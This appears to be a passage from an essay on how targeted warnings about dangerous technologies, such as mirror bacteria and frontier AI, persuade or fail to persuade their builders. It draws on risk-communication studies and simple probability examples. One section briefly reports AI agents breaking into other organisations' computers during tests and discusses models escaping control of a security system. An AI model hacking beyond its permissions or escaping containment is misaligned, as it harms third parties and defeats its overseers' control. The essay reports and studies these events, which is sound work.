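Adamala was persuaded by an investigation she took part in, not by the article, which came out after she had changed course. Involving other builders in such investigations may be a good way to persuade them, because people find it harder to dismiss a conclusion they helped to reach. But scientists who agree to investigate the dangers of their own work are probably more open-minded than those who refuse.

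Other scientists disagreed with the warning. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared it to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image enzymes at Westlake University in China, has argued that mirror organisms are still a long way off and that restrictions could hold back useful research on mirror molecules.

Scientists continued the discussion at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. One of the hardest questions is at what point research should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins, would help chemists make mirror drugs but also bring them closer to making a mirror cell. Two biologists who both oppose mirror bacteria could therefore disagree about whether an experiment with ribosomes is acceptable.

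The case is encouraging because a scientist gave up a project she had chosen and asked her colleagues to do the same. But stopping was unusually easy. Nobody was selling mirror bacteria, no company's value depended on them, and researchers could move to ordinary synthetic cells and keep using most of their skills. The scientists who issued the warning thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so it is only weak evidence of the warning's success that nobody has announced one since 2024.

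### Condemning AI companies by name

There are few enough AI companies that critics can name them all, and some critics think the companies should be condemned as well as named. In an online debate in 2025, one argued that people who think AI could kill everyone should be willing to call those who build it evil. In his view, people make moral judgements about other people more than about abstract risks, so an audience won't believe a danger is serious if those describing it stay friendly with those responsible. He added that safety advocates had spent about a decade talking politely to the companies and taking jobs at them, while the companies kept speeding up.

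One objection was that condemnation works only when most people already agree. In parts of India where most people are vegetarian, disapproval may deter people from eating meat. But when a small minority calls everyone else evil, onlookers may decide that the minority is in the wrong. The first critic replied that worried people are already a majority and don't know it. In a survey of Americans, 55 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 12 percent disagreed. But people can want governments to reduce that risk without thinking that an engineer at OpenAI is wicked.

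Other participants wanted to condemn the work but not the person, or the chief executives but not their staff. Either approach seems more likely to persuade employees. An engineer who hears that her project is wrong can leave it, but hearing that she is evil doesn't give her anything specific to do. Self-affirmation research suggests the accusation would also make her more defensive, because it threatens her view of herself as good.

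An OpenAI employee who worked on AI safety said during the debate that the tactic would make him less willing to engage with its supporters. He particularly objected to comparisons with Nazis. One employee's reaction isn't strong evidence, but it is what research on defensiveness would predict.

His reaction also doesn't settle whether condemnation would work, because its supporters want to influence other people too. Students may avoid a company that their friends despise, and politicians may find that company easier to regulate. A campaign could therefore harden current employees' attitudes and still slow a company down by making it harder to hire.

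The experiments on doctors and employers give little support to either side. The letters to doctors contained accurate comparisons and practical advice, and the press releases about employers described specific violations. Nobody tested a letter in which the Chief Medical Officer called the doctors evil. The results suggest, however, that critics who name a company should also say what it did and what it should do next.

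### Whether a company learns more from its own accidents

OpenAI announced training pauses in August and September 2026, both after incidents involving its own AI agents. Anthropic's agents had also broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In August, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

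Both companies had heard general warnings about AI for years, and their leaders had issued some of them, but neither had paused in this way. This suggests that evidence about their own systems moved them more than warnings about AI in general. A company can't blame its own accident on somebody less careful. The accident also gives managers a problem to fix, which is a smaller task than making AI safe, and a natural point to resume once they have fixed it.

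It can be perfectly reasonable to learn more from one's own accident than from someone else's. Suppose that a builder thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her safeguards are faulty. Faulty safeguards would lead to an accident 30 percent of the time, and sound ones 1 percent of the time. If she has an accident, the chance that her safeguards are faulty rises to

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 77%

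A rival's accident is weaker evidence, because the rival may do things differently. If the rival's accident is only twice as likely when her own safeguards are faulty, perhaps because they use some of the same methods, the chance rises to

(0.10 × 2) / (0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 18%

She should still take the rival's accident seriously, since it nearly doubles the chance that she has a problem, but she can reasonably react to it less strongly than to an accident of her own.

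The pauses aren't clear evidence that accidents changed anyone's beliefs about danger. Customers, journalists and politicians also learned of the incidents, so the companies had their reputations to protect. OpenAI's suspicion that Astra was Critical gave it a separate reason to slow down.

The comparison with general warnings is also partly unfair, because many people who issue those warnings want companies to stop for years or to agree to a worldwide halt. The companies' pauses after their own accidents mostly lasted weeks and covered part of their work. Critics might have had more success if they had asked only for a two-week pause to check for a particular fault.

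General warnings may also have helped prepare the companies. People who had worried for years about AI agents escaping control had reason to look for signs of it and to take it seriously when it happened. A company that had never heard these warnings might have fixed the technical fault and carried on.

A better test is whether companies that have had no accident pause too after a rival has one. If they do, the whole industry can learn from one company's accident. Otherwise, every company may need its own accident to learn, which is very dangerous with a technology whose first serious accident could be a catastrophe. Amodei tried to avoid this by asking every leading company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

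Companies could also learn from tests in which failure is harmless. If an inspector showed a builder that her own model would escape from a realistic imitation of her security system, the builder would have evidence about her own work before anyone got hurt. The colon cancer study suggests that she might still reject the result, but she would find it harder to dispute an escape she had watched than a number from a computer.

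### Accusing the wrong builder and missing the right one

A targeted warning, unlike a general one, can accuse someone falsely. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Reminder letters sent to GP practices cut antibiotic prescribing by 3.3%* quotes the objection that some doctors prescribe more antibiotics because of the patients they have. Hallsworth and colleagues adjusted the figures for patients' age and sex, and removed two practices that specialised in treating homeless people. They also left out 79 practices with extremely high rates, in case the data were wrong or the practices were unusual. These steps protected some doctors from an unfair letter, but leaving out the 79 practices may also have spared some of the heaviest overprescribers.

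False accusations are hard to avoid when most builders are safe. Suppose that 10 of 100 builders are unsafe, and that an assessor correctly identifies 80 percent of the unsafe ones but wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. He will name

10 × 80% + 90 × 10% = 8 + 9 = 17 builders

More than half of the builders he names are safe. A private letter does them little damage, because they can reply with an explanation. After a press release, they could lose customers or funding before anyone checks, so critics need stronger evidence to name a builder publicly than to write to one privately.

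Builders who are not named may conclude that they are safe, and in this example they would have some reason to. Only 2 of the 83 unnamed builders are unsafe, so an unnamed builder's chance of being unsafe falls from 10 percent to about 2.4 percent. But if the assessor had time to examine only 20 of the 100 builders, chosen at random, he would name three or four, and that chance would fall only to about 8.7 percent. A builder who was never examined could easily assume that she had passed.

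The 2014 letters targeted only the highest-prescribing fifth of practices, though researchers believe that practices at every level prescribe some antibiotics unnecessarily. Hallsworth and colleagues calculated that even if all the high prescribers in the trial had received letters, prescribing across England would have fallen by only 0.85 percent. A warning that works well on the worst tenth or fifth of a field may leave most of the problem in place if everybody contributes to it.

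Companies don't always relax when a warning names another company. In Johnson's study, employers near a publicised workplace improved, probably because they thought they could be next. Critics of a technology could try to create the same expectation by announcing how many builders they have examined and when they will examine the rest.

### Why people hesitate to give warnings

In *Crying wolf* (2024), Caviola, Coleman and colleagues report that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they expected others to blame them if nothing happened. They feared looking alarmist and being held responsible for wasting society's resources. The ten studies had 5,342 participants, including local policymakers, legal experts and AI researchers.

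A good warning about an unlikely disaster will usually look like a mistake. If an expert correctly judges that a project has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, there is a 95 percent chance that it will not cause one. Even if she gives ten such warnings about unrelated projects, and is right about the odds every time, there is about a 60 percent chance that none of the disasters will occur, and her critics could then say she had been wrong ten times.

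Caviola and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to give a warning when they would be the only one giving it and when the risk was speculative. Both conditions often apply to warnings about new technologies. Naming a company probably adds to the reluctance, because the company can reply, complain to the critic's employer or sue. The people who know most about the company's mistakes often work there, or hope to work somewhere similar, and have the most to lose.

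Caviola and colleagues suggest letting experts give warnings anonymously. This would protect an engineer who wanted to report her employer, but it would also make it easier to falsely accuse a rival. Readers couldn't tell whether an anonymous critic was an expert, and the builder could dismiss the critic as someone who didn't understand the project. For the letters to English doctors, by contrast, the researchers chose the Chief Medical Officer as the sender partly because doctors would find her credible.

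An independent organisation could reduce this conflict by checking who the experts are and what evidence they have, then publishing the warning under its own name. Builders would know that qualified people had made the accusation but not which ones, though in a field as small as mirror biology they could probably guess.
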